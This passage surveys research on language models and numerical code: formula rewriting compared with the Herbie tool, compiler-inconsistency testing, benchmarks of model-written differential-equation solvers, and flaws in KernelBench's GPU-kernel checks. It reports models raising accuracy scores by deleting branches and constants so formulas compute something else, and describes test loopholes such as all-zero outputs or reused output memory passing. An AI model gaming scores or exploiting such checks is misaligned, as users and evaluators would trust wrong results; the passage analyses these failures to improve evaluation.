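Such a leftover is harmless if the program only prints it or adds it to something larger, but it matters if the program divides by it or checks whether it is zero to decide whether a matrix has an inverse. Only cases like the last two fit Nguyen and colleagues' description of the QR inputs as leading to "catastrophic numerical failures".

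FPGen's largest errors have a similar origin. The condition number of a sum is the total of its terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the sum. For Guo and Rubio-González's four numbers, that is about 196 / 10⁻¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹⁸, so the problem is extremely ill-conditioned. An input like this shows that the routine can return a meaningless result, but not that a better routine exists.

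Once the relative error passes 1, no digit is correct, so the error's exact size adds little information. Counting the routines on which a searcher found an error above 0.5 is more informative. In the earlier version's results, the six models together found such errors in nine routines, Phi 4 alone in six, and FPGen in seven. The models and FPGen combined found them in 13, so each found failures that the other missed.

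### How Herbie repairs a formula

*Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions* (Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2015) introduced Herbie, a tool that repairs formulas by searching through algebraic rewrites. Herbie first samples 256 random inputs evenly from the bit patterns of floating-point numbers, so that very large and very small values are well represented. For each input, it compares the formula's fp64 result with an accurate answer computed in much higher precision.

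Next, to find the operation at fault, it gives each operation exact arguments, performs only that operation in fp64, and measures the error. For the small root of x² + bx + 1, (−b + √(b² − 4)) / 2, it identifies the addition of −b and the square root, where the cancellation occurs.

Herbie then rewrites that operation using a database of rules, which held 126 rules in 2015. The rules are ordinary facts of algebra and trigonometry and include no knowledge of numerical methods. One rule replaces x − y with (x² − y²)/(x + y). Applying it to the small root and cancelling the b² terms gives −2 / (b + √(b² − 4)), the familiar stable form, which equals 1 divided by the large root.

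Some formulas have no accurate rearrangement near zero or infinity, so Herbie also tries series expansions, such as x + x²/2 + x³/6 for eˣ − 1 near zero. It keeps every candidate that is best on at least one sampled input, and after three rounds it joins the remaining candidates with "if" statements. It adds a branch only if doing so reduces the error by at least one bit on average. For the general quadratic formula it produced three branches, one of them for b above 10¹²⁷, where b² begins to approach the largest value fp64 can represent.

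The 2015 version of Herbie improved the accuracy of all 28 examples from a numerical-methods textbook, by up to 60 bits, and the repaired formulas typically took 40% longer to run. In a clustering program, one formula had 17 bits of error. The programmer had reduced this to ten by hand, and Herbie reduced it to four. According to its release notes, Herbie 2.3 now explores all its candidates in parallel instead of picking them one at a time.

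Herbie's rules are true for real numbers, so most of its rewrites are mathematically equivalent to the original formula. Its series expansions are approximations and must be used only within the range where they hold. A language model is not limited to these methods and can return any formula.

### Stable rewrites that compute something else

Nguyen and colleagues built their test formulas by nesting formulas from Herbie's benchmark inside one another, so that the answers couldn't have been in the models' training data. This also made some of the formulas unlike those a scientist would write. In the earlier version, the formulas averaged 106 operations, and the longest had 2,474. Each model made one attempt without feedback, then up to five more in which it was given the measured accuracy of its previous rewrites. They ran Herbie five times with different random seeds and counted the best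 result.

By this measure, Herbie improved 82.6% of the formulas and the best model improved 80.4%. At least one model improved 422 of the 431 formulas that Herbie could not.

The trouble is that the earlier version scored accuracy without requiring the rewrite to be equivalent. One of its success stories is the formula

x(x − 1)e²ʸ / fmod(eʸ, √cos y)²,

where fmod(a, b) is the remainder when a is divided by b. Qwen 3 replaced the squared remainder with cos y, the square of the divisor, and scored 100%. But a remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the two formulas disagree for every valid input unless x is 0 or 1. At x = 2 and y = 0.5, the original gives 10.73 and the rewrite 6.19. The rewrite could only have scored 100% by comparison with a more precise evaluation of itself. (Herbie's answer was wrong there as well. It replaced eʸ with 1 + y, which is close only for small y, and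 its formula gives 14.2.)

A second example mixes a sound repair with a change of meaning. Write s for x²(3 − 2x). The original formula is

- s · log(s) / log(y + 1), if log(y + 1) is below about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰³;
- s · (log(s) − log(log(y + 1))), otherwise.

In fp64, y + 1 rounds to 1 for every positive y below about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The program then computes log(y + 1) as 0, takes the first branch by mistake, and divides by zero. Replacing log(y + 1) with log1p(y) fixes this fault. The gpt-oss model made that replacement, but it also dropped the second branch and used the first formula everywhere. The measured accuracy rose from 25.9% to 99.9%, but at x = 0.5 and y = 1 the rewrite gives −0.5 instead of the correct −0.163.

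The set-up encouraged such changes. The model received feedback on the accuracy of its rewrite, but not on whether the function was still the same, and the best score of the five attempts counted. The model could also narrow the range of allowed inputs, though it was supposed to do so only where the new formula required it. Deleting the difficult part of a formula is often the easiest way to improve such a score. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed the branches from 28% to 32% of the formulas that had them. The models removed constants of more than 15 digits from 33% to 77% of the formulas that contained them, compared with 1.1% for Herbie.

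Deleting a branch isn't always wrong. Another of the test formulas has three:

- x¹⁰ − y³/(2x¹⁰), if x¹⁰ is below −1.51 × 10²⁹;
- √(x²⁰ + y³), if x¹⁰ is below 5.58 × 10²⁹;
- x¹⁰ + y³/(2x¹⁰), otherwise.

The first branch can never run, because x¹⁰ is never negative for real x. The other two branches meet where |x| is about 943. For x = 10³⁰ and y = 10¹¹⁰, the last branch should return about 10³⁰⁰. But y³ is 10³³⁰, which overflows, so the program returns infinity.

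Herbie rearranged the fraction to multiply ½y² by x⁻¹⁰ and then by y, using a fused multiply-add to combine the second multiplication with the addition of x¹⁰. With the same inputs, the intermediate values are about 5 × 10²¹⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁸¹ and 5 × 10²⁹, which are all within range, and the answer is correct. The gain at these inputs comes from avoiding the overflow, although Nguyen and colleagues credit the fused instruction with preserving precision. Together with extra case splits, Herbie's changes raised the formula's accuracy by 21%. The models rearranged the terms to look simpler but left the overflow in place. Detecting it would have required working out the size of y³, and tests on InterFLOPBench had already shown that models are weak at tracking intermediate values.

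### Results with an equivalence check

The latest version counts a rewrite only if its results stay within 4 ULPs of the original formula's. The comparison with Herbie changes considerably:

| | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 2,470 | 2,037 |
| Equivalence check | none | within 4 ULPs |
| Improved by Herbie | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Improved by the best single model | 80.4% | 45.5% (Opus 4.8) |
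| Improved by at least one model | not comparable | 67.2% |
| Herbie's failures that a model improved | 422 of 431 | 79 of 129 |

Nguyen and colleagues report 67.2% for the models, but this must be the pooled figure, since the best model, Opus 4.8, reached only 45.5%. The fairest comparison between one model and one tool is therefore 45.5% with 93.7%. The formulas and some of the models also differ between the versions, so the check alone may not explain the whole change.

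The check rejected 46.3% of Opus's rewrites and 85.7% of Phi 4's. If Opus's two percentages are both shares of all formulas, about 54% of its rewrites passed, and roughly 85% of those improved accuracy. So Opus is fairly good at making a formula stable, and most of its failures come from changing what the formula computes.

Models are still useful alongside Herbie. They improved 79 formulas that Herbie couldn't, which raises the total share improved from 93.7% to 97.5%. The models improved about 68% of the formulas that Herbie could handle and 61% of those it couldn't, so the formulas that are hard for Herbie are only slightly harder for models than the others. This suggests letting models propose rewrites and testing them with a conventional tool, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Untested rewrites are risky, and in at least one case a model proposed a wrong fix for a real library.

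### Could the check reject good repairs?

One of the rewrites that worked replaces 1 − cos u with 2 sin²(u/2). The two are equal for every real u, by the half-angle identity. For small u the subtraction causes cancellation, which the new form avoids because it only multiplies. In fp64 the two formulas give:

| u | 1 − cos u | 2 sin²(u/2) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.459697694… | 0.459697694… | a few ULPs at most |
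| 10⁻⁷ | 4.996 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.000 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 5 trillion ULPs |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 5.000 × 10⁻¹⁷ | over 4 × 10¹⁸ ULPs |

The results differ exactly where the original is wrong. A rule requiring the two columns to agree within 4 ULPs would accept the repair at u = 1, where it isn't needed, and reject it at u = 10⁻⁷, where the original is wrong. It would also accept a "repair" that left the formula unchanged.

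To avoid penalizing good repairs, the check has to compare the rewrite with the true value, found by evaluating the original formula in high precision. Herbie scores its candidates this way. The earlier version of the study used 256 bits for all its reference values, which isn't enough when |u| is below about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. At u = 10⁻⁵⁰, cos u differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, so it rounds to 1 in 256 bits and the reference value of 1 − cos u would be 0. The unstable formula also returns 0 and would be marked correct, while the repair would return the correct 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ and fail.

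Such inputs are not rare in this kind of test. For variables without a stated range, Nguyen and colleagues sample evenly across orders of magnitude. If they sampled the whole fp64 range, more than 40% of u values would be this small.

Herbie used to raise the precision until the first 64 bits of the answer stopped changing, and Panchekha and colleagues needed up to 2,989 bits for some formulas. This rule could stop too early if the answer stayed at 0 through several increases. Panchekha explains in *Herbie Performance in 2024* that the current tool uses interval arithmetic instead. It computes a lower and an upper bound for the true value, so an interval from 0 to a tiny number shows that the precision is still too low.

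Some of the rewrites counted in the 46.3% and 85.7% rejection rates may therefore be sound repairs, but most probably aren't, given how often models deleted branches and constants in the earlier version. The check could also pass a bad rewrite, such as one that drops a rarely used branch, because agreement at a few hundred sampled inputs doesn't prove that two formulas are equal.

The cosine example does not show an ability that Herbie lacks, either. *Trigonometry B*, a University of Washington page of Herbie results, includes a rewrite of (1 − tan² x)/(1 + tan² x) that uses cos(x + x), so the tool can use double-angle identities. Near zero, it could also use the series u²/2 − u⁴/24. Its search may have missed the identity inside a longer formula, and a model's familiarity with textbook tricks helps in such cases.

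### Programs whose results depend on the compiler

Models can also expose instability by writing new programs. The same C code can give different results when compiled with different compilers. One compiler may use a fused multiply-add where another rounds twice, an aggressive optimization setting may reorder a sum, and CPU and GPU math libraries differ. *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers* (Wang and Rubio-González, 2025) introduced LLM4FP, which uses a model to write programs that reveal such differences.

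LLM4FP prompts GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, for short programs that each compute one number. In about half the prompts, LLM4FP gives a grammar that the program must follow. In the rest, it shows an earlier program whose result differed between compilers and asks for a new variation, for instance with deeper nesting or other library functions. It then compiles each program with two CPU compilers, gcc and clang, and one GPU compiler, nvcc, at six optimisation settings. It counts an inconsistency whenever two compilers' results differ in any bit at the same setting. Testing 1,000 programs with three pairs of compilers at six settings gives 18,000 comparisons.

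| Method | Inconsistent comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Varity (random generator, no model) | 11.93% | 31 minutes |
| Model with a plain prompt | 13.43% | 3 h 24 min |
| Model with the grammar | 15.80% | 3 h 17 min |
| LLM4FP (grammar and earlier successes) | 26.56% | 3 h 22 min |

Most of the gain came from showing the model its earlier successes, without which it was only slightly better than random generation. Over 92% of LLM4FP's inconsistencies were between two ordinary non-zero numbers, differences a user would hardly notice, whereas most of Varity's involved infinities or NaNs.

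Wang and Rubio-González compare LLM4FP and Varity on equal numbers of programs, which favours LLM4FP because it is slower. Varity found about 70 inconsistencies per minute and LLM4FP about 24. Counting only differences between ordinary numbers, LLM4FP still found more, at about 22 per minute compared with roughly 13 for Varity.

Compilers may legitimately round differently, so not every difference is a bug. Some of the programs may also be faulty. With optimisation and fused multiply-add switched off, gcc and clang should almost always agree, because they perform the same operations and use the same mathematical library. They disagreed on only about five of Varity's 1,000 programs, each time in a single digit. On LLM4FP's programs they disagreed about 88 times, and on average 13 of the 16 digits differed. Rounding could cause this if a program magnified a tiny initial difference. Another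 plausible cause is undefined behaviour, such as reading a variable before setting it, for which the C language prescribes no result. The model was told to avoid undefined behaviour, but LLM4FP doesn't check for it, and Wang and Rubio-González list it as a possible source of false positives.

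## Benchmarks in which models write differential-equation solvers

A differential equation describes how fast a quantity changes, and a solver is a program that computes the quantity in small steps. A single subtraction that loses precision can ruin a solver's result, but an unstable method is a greater danger because it magnifies small errors at every step until they overwhelm the answer. Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested language models on writing whole solvers. Most compare the solver's output with a reference solution, which measures the total error but doesn't identify its source.

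### Step-size limits and stiffness

The equation y′ = −1000y with y(0) = 1 has the exact solution e^(−1000t), which falls below 10⁻⁸ by t = 0.02 and stays practically zero after that.

The simplest solver, explicit Euler, takes steps of length h and uses the slope at the start of each step:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h(−1000yₙ) = (1 − 1000h)yₙ.

The values shrink only if 1 − 1000h lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 0.002. Implicit Euler uses the slope at the end of the step:

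yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h(−1000yₙ₊₁), which gives yₙ₊₁ = yₙ / (1 + 1000h).

This divisor is greater than 1 for every positive h, so the values always shrink. At t = 0.1, where the true value is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, the two methods give:

| Step h | Steps | Explicit Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 200 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 6.0 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.002 | 50 | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.0025 | 40 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻²² |
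| 0.01 | 10 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

None of the implicit results has a correct digit, but all are within 10⁻¹⁰ of the true value, which is good enough for most purposes. However, each implicit step requires solving an equation for yₙ₊₁. Here that takes one division, but in a large simulation it can mean solving millions of equations together.

An equation is stiff if stability forces an explicit method to take far smaller steps than accuracy requires. To reach t = 10 in this example, explicit Euler needs at least 5,000 steps, nearly all of them after the solution has decayed. In practice, stiff problems usually combine fast and slow processes, such as a chemical reaction in which one substance reacts within milliseconds and another over hours.

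Higher precision delays the effects of instability but doesn't prevent them. With h = 0.01, each step multiplies the existing error by −9, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 1 after 17 steps. An initial error of 10⁻³⁴ does so after 36. After about 320 steps, the values overflow and then become NaN. With h = 0.0021, the factor is only −1.1, and an error of 10⁻¹⁶ takes 387 steps to reach 1, so a short test run could look fine.

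Partial differential equations, or PDEs, involve space as well as time, and a solver typically divides space into cells. For the diffusion equation ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² with cells of width Δx, the fastest component of the usual finite-difference approximation decays at a rate of about 4ν/Δx². If ν is 0.01 and 158 cells cover a unit length, that rate is about 1,000, and explicit Euler is again stable only with time steps below 0.002. Doubling the number of cells cuts the limit to 0.0005, so a programmer who refines the grid without shortening the time step can make a working program unstable.

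*Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which GPT-4 wrote a finite-difference solver for the porous medium equation. In this equation the rate of diffusion depends on the solution itself, so the limit on the time step changes during the run. GPT-4 overlooked this limit, so its program was still wrong after several attempts.

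### Discretisation error and rounding error

A stable solver for the right equation still has discretisation error, because it replaces a continuous process with finite steps. For y′ = −y with y(0) = 1, the true value at t = 1 is 0.367879. Explicit Euler with h = 0.001 gives 0.367695, a relative error of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding in fp64 adds a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹³ over the 1,000 steps, which is billions of times smaller.

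In a low-precision format, rounding error can exceed discretisation error. Just below 1, bf16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart. The first step should reduce y from 1 to 0.999, but bf16 rounds that back to 1. The same happens at every later step, so the program returns 1 instead of 0.368. A shorter step would reduce the discretisation error in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 y would still stay at 1.

A program may also solve the wrong equation, for example because of a wrong sign or boundary condition. The four sources of error respond differently to changes in the computation:

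| Source of error | Finer grid and shorter time steps | More significant bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation | Result settles on a wrong answer | No help |
| Discretisation | Error shrinks | No help |
| Instability in time | Error disappears once the step is below the limit | Only delays the failure |
| Rounding | Error usually grows with the number of steps | Error shrinks |

### Choosing a method for ordinary differential equations

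*SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng et al., 2025) tests whether models choose a suitable method for ordinary differential equations, which have a single independent variable such as time. Its diagnostic dataset contains equations that look stiff but simplify to non-stiff ones. A similar equation is y′ = −1000(sin²t + cos²t)y + 999y, which simplifies to y′ = −y. The score is the share of equations for which the model picks an explicit solver.

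The basic prompt asked for an analysis and a choice between an explicit and an implicit solver. A guided prompt added an instruction to simplify the equation and rules of thumb for stiffness. On equations disguised with trigonometry, guidance raised GPT-4.1's score from 21.7% to 100% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 17.4% to 56.5%. Qwen3 8B scored 100% on all three types of disguise without guidance when it was allowed to reason step by step.

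Because "explicit" is always the correct answer, a program that always gave that answer would also score 100%. The dataset therefore can't show whether guidance improved the models' algebra or just made them more likely to answer "explicit". It also doesn't test the more dangerous mistake of using an explicit method on a stiff problem. One rule in the guided prompt, that eigenvalues far below −1000 imply stiffness, could even encourage that mistake. For example, the rule wouldn't flag y′ = −100y, whose eigenvalue is −100, as stiff, but explicit Euler needs at least 50,000 steps to remain stable up to t = 1,000.

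The other dataset, ODE-1000, contains 1,000 problems described in words, about half of which were meant to be stiff. The model has to derive the equation and write a program that calls SciPy's general-purpose solver. Gaonkar and colleagues measured how many programs ran, and how many of those came within 1% of the exact solution. They used 900 problems to fine-tune small models and 100 for testing, so the published percentages convert to whole numbers:

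| Model | Ran and within 1%: before → after fine-tuning | Ran but not within 1%: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17 → 85 | 10 → 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 → 87 | 11 → 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85 → 94 | 8 → 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86 → 93 | 10 → 5 |

Fine-tuning the two weakest models eliminated most of the crashes but slightly increased the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. Larger reasoning models such as Qwen3 8B came close to 100% with a good prompt and no fine-tuning.

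ODE-1000 is a fairly easy test. GPT-4.1 wrote the problems and sample solutions, and Gaonkar and colleagues kept only the problems for which GPT-4.1's code ran and was accurate. SciPy's solver also shortens its steps automatically when it estimates that the error is too large. An explicit method on a stiff problem will therefore usually be slow but accurate, and the benchmark doesn't score speed.

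### PDEAgent-Bench

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests PDE solvers on 645 problems from 11 families, including heat flow, waves, elasticity and fluid flow. Models write their programs with one of three finite-element libraries: DOLFINx and Firedrake, which use Python, or deal.II, which uses C++. Each program has to pass three stages:

1. It runs and returns finite numbers in the required format.
2. Its relative error is at most ten times that of a baseline solver, or 10⁻⁶ if that is larger.
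3. It takes at most three times as long as the baseline.

For 536 problems, the benchmark's designers chose an exact solution first and derived the problem from it. For example, they might choose u = sin(πx) sin(πy) and calculate that −∇²u = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy). The model receives the equation with this right-hand side and the boundary values, and has to recover u. For the other 109 problems, the reference is a numerical solution computed at higher resolution.

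The table gives the percentage of problems that passed all three stages. In the last column, GPT-5.4 had up to three attempts and received feedback after each failure.

| Library | Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 645 | 54.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| Firedrake | 510 | 32.4 | 45.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| deal.II | 313 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 19.2 | 26.8 |

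Most models failed mainly at the first stage, but many of the stronger models' programs also failed at the later two. With Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini's programs ran but were too inaccurate, and another 32.4% passed everything. This means that between 73% and 100% ran, and between 40% and 55% of those failed on accuracy. With deal.II, Gemini's programs were more often too slow, and 35.1% were accurate but missed the time limit.

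A program can fail the accuracy stage by a small margin. One of Gemini's solvers failed with a relative error of 9.92 × 10⁻⁴, when the limit was 9.02 × 10⁻⁴. Other limits are much looser. The limit for the least certain reference solution is 0.49, so a program could be off by almost half and still pass. Such loose limits are rare, and the median is 2.3 × 10⁻³. The ranking of the top models on DOLFINx stayed the same when the designers made the limits five times stricter or ten times looser.

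Many of the remaining failures seem to involve numerical methods rather than unfamiliar software. When Gemini received a working program skeleton and had to fill in only the mathematical parts and solver settings, its pass rates rose by just 2 to 4 percentage points. Problems involving Stokes flow, the slow movement of a viscous fluid, were among the hardest, and the best model solved only 34.4% of them with DOLFINx. The solver has to approximate velocity and pressure in compatible ways, or the computed pressure can oscillate wildly.

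A sample problem in the benchmark's documentation shows that instability can also come from the spatial grid. A flow carries a substance at speed 100 in each direction while the substance diffuses with coefficient 0.001. A plain central-difference scheme can produce false oscillations unless the cells are narrower than about 2 × 0.001/100 = 0.00002, or 50,000 cells along each side of a unit square. The practical solution is a stabilised method, and a model has to infer from the coefficients that one is needed.

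These models date from the first half of 2026. Newer models would probably do better, judging by Hamdi and colleagues' results on other finite-element tasks.

### What debugging and refinement add

*CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on writing solvers for five equations. If a program failed, the model received the error message and could try again up to four times. These retries raised the average share of working programs from 41% to 84%. For compressible fluid flow, the hardest case, 16.6% worked at the first attempt.

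The next steps improved accuracy. Each model wrote 32 solvers, and Li and colleagues kept the one closest to the reference solution. They then gave models some of the best solvers with their measured errors and asked for improvements. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average relative error over the five equations (a geometric mean) fell as follows:

| Procedure | Average error |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.149 |
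| With debugging | 0.087 |
| Best of 32, with debugging | 0.0052 |
| With refinement as well | 0.0044 |

Debugging cut the error by a factor of 1.7, choosing the best of 32 solvers by a further factor of 17, and refinement by a factor of only 1.2. But choosing the best solver this way requires a reference solution, which a scientist with a new equation usually doesn't have. That scientist is therefore closer to the second row of the table, with an average error of about 9%. *PDEAgent-Bench* found a consistent result when it ran CodePDE with GPT-5.4 but without feedback from execution. The pass rate on DOLFINx was 44.7%, slightly below the 46.0% for GPT-5.4 alone.

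Li and colleagues report that refined solvers beat hand-written ones on four of the five equations, but two of those wins mean little. On one equation, the refined solver's error was 0.478% and the hand-written solver's was 0.480%. On the advection equation, which moves a shape along without changing it, the hand-written solver uses the exact solution and still has an error of 0.103%. The reference data are therefore probably slightly wrong, and a model's solver with an error of 0.082% may have done better by reproducing some of their errors. The gains on the other two equations were larger. For compressible flow, the best refined solver had an error of 1.31%, compared with 1.89% for the hand-written one.

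The exception was a reaction-diffusion equation, on which the hand-written solver had an error of 0.23% and the best refined model-written solver had an error of 1.74%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the reaction term, which the hand-written solver computes with an exact formula and the models usually approximated in steps. That may not fully explain it, because before refinement the established package py-pde and the best solvers from six models all had errors of about 22%. Time-stepping errors should vary with the step size, so this agreement suggests a shared assumption or a peculiarity of the reference data.

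Some newer systems give models numerical feedback that doesn't require a known answer. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes AutoNumerics, which tests candidate solvers on coarse grids before finer ones. It can also score them by their residual, the amount by which the computed solution fails to satisfy the equation. A residual helps only if the equation in the check is correct, because a model that puts the same wrong sign in both the solver and the check can get a tiny residual. Another system, AI CFD Scientist, has a vision-language model inspect images of simulated flows. It caught 14 of 16 planted failures that the solver-level checks had missed.

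### Which errors the benchmarks can tell apart

*PDEAgent-Bench* separates programs that crash, are inaccurate or are slow, but each group can contain several kinds of numerical error. An unstable solver that reaches NaN fails the first stage, along with programs that have syntax errors. If the solver stops while its numbers are still finite, it fails the second stage, as do programs with a wrong boundary condition or too coarse a grid. An explicit solver that stays stable by taking tiny steps may fail only on speed.

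CodePDE also checks convergence, meaning whether the results settle as the grid becomes finer. This can reveal instability, and 60.5% of the solvers for compressible flow failed the check. It is less useful for detecting solvers that use the wrong equations. GPT-4o mini had a failure rate of only 8.6% across the benchmark, largely because it used simple methods, but the best of its 32 solvers for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, had an error of 99%. Wan and colleagues list another benchmark, CFDLLMBench, that combines convergence checks with reference solutions on 24 problems. Using both helps identify the cause of an error, because a program that converges to something other than the reference has probably solved the wrong problem.

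Wu and colleagues asked models to extend a fluid-simulation library and gave each model ten attempts per task. OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded every time at adapting the solver to fluids whose viscosity varies with the flow, but failed every time at adding new boundary conditions. The system's debugging step ran the code and passed on only the errors the Python interpreter reported, so it could not detect a boundary condition that ran but was mathematically wrong.

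None of these benchmarks isolates ordinary fp64 rounding. The strictest accuracy limit in *PDEAgent-Bench* is 10⁻⁶, and ODE-1000 accepts errors of up to 1%. The inaccurate root of the quadratic equation at b = 10,000, which has a relative error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, would pass both. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids cancellation, except where cancellation would lose enough digits to push the solution's error past the benchmark's limit.

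Wan and colleagues describe a study by Oschatz and colleagues that does separate rounding error from discretisation error. It combined program analysis with mathematical proofs to bound both errors for a solver of the one-dimensional Poisson equation. The process was only partly automatic and covered one simple equation, so it is still far from a general test of model-written solvers.

Sometimes the error is in the benchmark. SciCode is a collection of scientific programming problems that includes heat and wave-like equations. According to Wan and colleagues, an audit found 192 defects that could cause the benchmark to reject correct programs, including wrong reference outputs and unsuitable numerical tolerances. The defects were in 58 of the 64 problems in the corrected version.

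## How numerically wrong code passes automatic tests

The defects in SciCode could make correct programs fail, but automatic tests also pass programs whose numbers are wrong. Many of the best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that run an operation such as a matrix product on a graphics processor. Researchers usually test model-written GPU kernels with KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues released in 2025.

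KernelBench has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. For each problem, the model receives a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and writes a replacement that should run faster. The benchmark compares the two programs' outputs and reports the speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the replacement's.

### The closeness test

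Two correct kernels often differ in the last few bits, because they add numbers in different orders. KernelBench therefore accepts an output x in place of the reference value y if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|,

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. Every entry of the output has to pass. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, notes that the benchmark draws five random inputs, all of the same shape. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, quote code that sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for fp32 and to 0.01 for the 16-bit formats. Other studies give different values, possibly because they used different versions.

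The relative term allows error in proportion to the answer, which is how rounding error usually scales. Storing a number in bf16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so a bf16 test needs some relative tolerance. The absolute term matters for entries near zero. If numbers of size 1 cancel and leave a sum of 0.00001, the rounding error can exceed the sum, and a purely relative test would reject a good kernel.

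The right absolute tolerance depends on the size of the numbers in the calculation, but KernelBench uses the same value for every problem in a given format. With both tolerances at 0.01, the test allows these errors:

| Correct value y | Largest accepted error | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 101% |
| 0.0000025 | 0.010000025 | 400,000% |

If a kernel returns 0 where the correct value is y, the error is |y|, so that entry passes whenever |y| is at most atol / (1 − rtol), or about 0.0101. If every correct entry is smaller than that, an all-zero output passes.

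### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

KernelBench's softmax problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 scores. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so they average about 2.5 millionths, and Agarwal and colleagues give 4.0 millionths as the largest. The bf16 tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times the average, so an output of all zeros passes easily. It also passes at the fp32 tolerance of 0.0001. Of the 60 single-operation problems that Agarwal and colleagues examined, an output of all zeros passes on four in bf16 and two in fp32.

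Two wrong softmax kernels passed the test in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. One of them split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 scores and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so the row's probabilities added up to 384 instead of 1. A typical entry was hundreds of times too large but still only about 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. The kernel had a measured speedup of 1.741x, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. It would have failed at the fp32 tolerance, although an all-zero output would still pass.

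The other kernel had a measured speedup of 283, but it wrote only 0.3% of the output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. Both figures fit a kernel that handled only 1,024 of the 393,216 scores in each row, a fraction of 0.0026. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because a speedup of 283 is physically impossible for an operation limited by memory speed. A wrong kernel with a believable speedup might have gone unnoticed for longer, as the chunked one did. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have exposed both kernels.

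Many of KernelBench's problems are now larger, which makes the timings more realistic. But softmax probabilities shrink as rows get longer, so the change may have weakened the correctness test for softmax.

### Errors in the measuring code

Agarwal and colleagues also report making ten measurement errors over 19 experiments. Each led them to a confident but wrong conclusion before they found it. Once, they forgot to reset the random seed before building the second network, so the reference and the candidate had different weights, and three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of 140%. Another time, they computed relative errors with a floor of 10⁻¹² on the denominator, and correct convolutions appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. They also retracted a real speedup because their timing loop let the processor slow down between trials.

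They later built a benchmark of 12 problems from recommender systems. In the first draft, the largest correct output of one problem was 0.0125, barely above the bf16 tolerance, so they had almost repeated the flaw they had criticised in KernelBench. Running a hand-written kernel known to be correct through the whole pipeline exposed four of the ten errors. This check can reveal a test that rejects good code, but detecting a test that accepts everything requires running a kernel known to be wrong.

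Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found in *Kevin* that KernelBench could pass a kernel that computed only part of its output correctly. The benchmark ran the reference program first, and the tested kernel could then receive the same block of memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answers, so the parts the kernel didn't compute were already filled in. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the tested kernel first.

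### Later steps that hide an error

An error in an intermediate result can disappear in the next operation. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a kernel that should add 64 numbers in each column but adds only half of them. The program then applies GELU, a function common in neural networks that is close to x for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x.

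With KernelBench's random inputs, the half-column sums usually lie between −10 and −4. If the kernel returns −5 where the correct sum is −10, GELU turns −5 into about −0.0000014 and −10 into practically 0, so the error shrinks from 5 to about a millionth. The error would exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the half-column sum were above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 output entries, the sum never rose above −3.7, so testing more random inputs of the same kind would hardly have helped. If the network's weights changed so that the sums became positive, the same kernel would return 5 instead of 10.

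Biberstein and colleagues found this error with Dirigo, a tool that uses a constraint solver instead of relying on random inputs. Dirigo picks one entry of the output, works out its formula in both the AI-written kernel and the reference, and uses the solver to check whether any input makes the formulas differ. Of 6,988 AI-written kernels that KernelBench's test had accepted, Dirigo found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong and showed that 1,646 were equivalent to the reference at every output entry.

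Dirigo treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so the 600 errors are mistakes in the calculation itself, such as a wrong loop limit, and don't include kernels whose only fault is rounding. Dirigo also counts an unstable formula as equivalent if it is algebraically correct, so some of the 1,646 could still lose accuracy on difficult inputs.

### Inputs that never trigger the error

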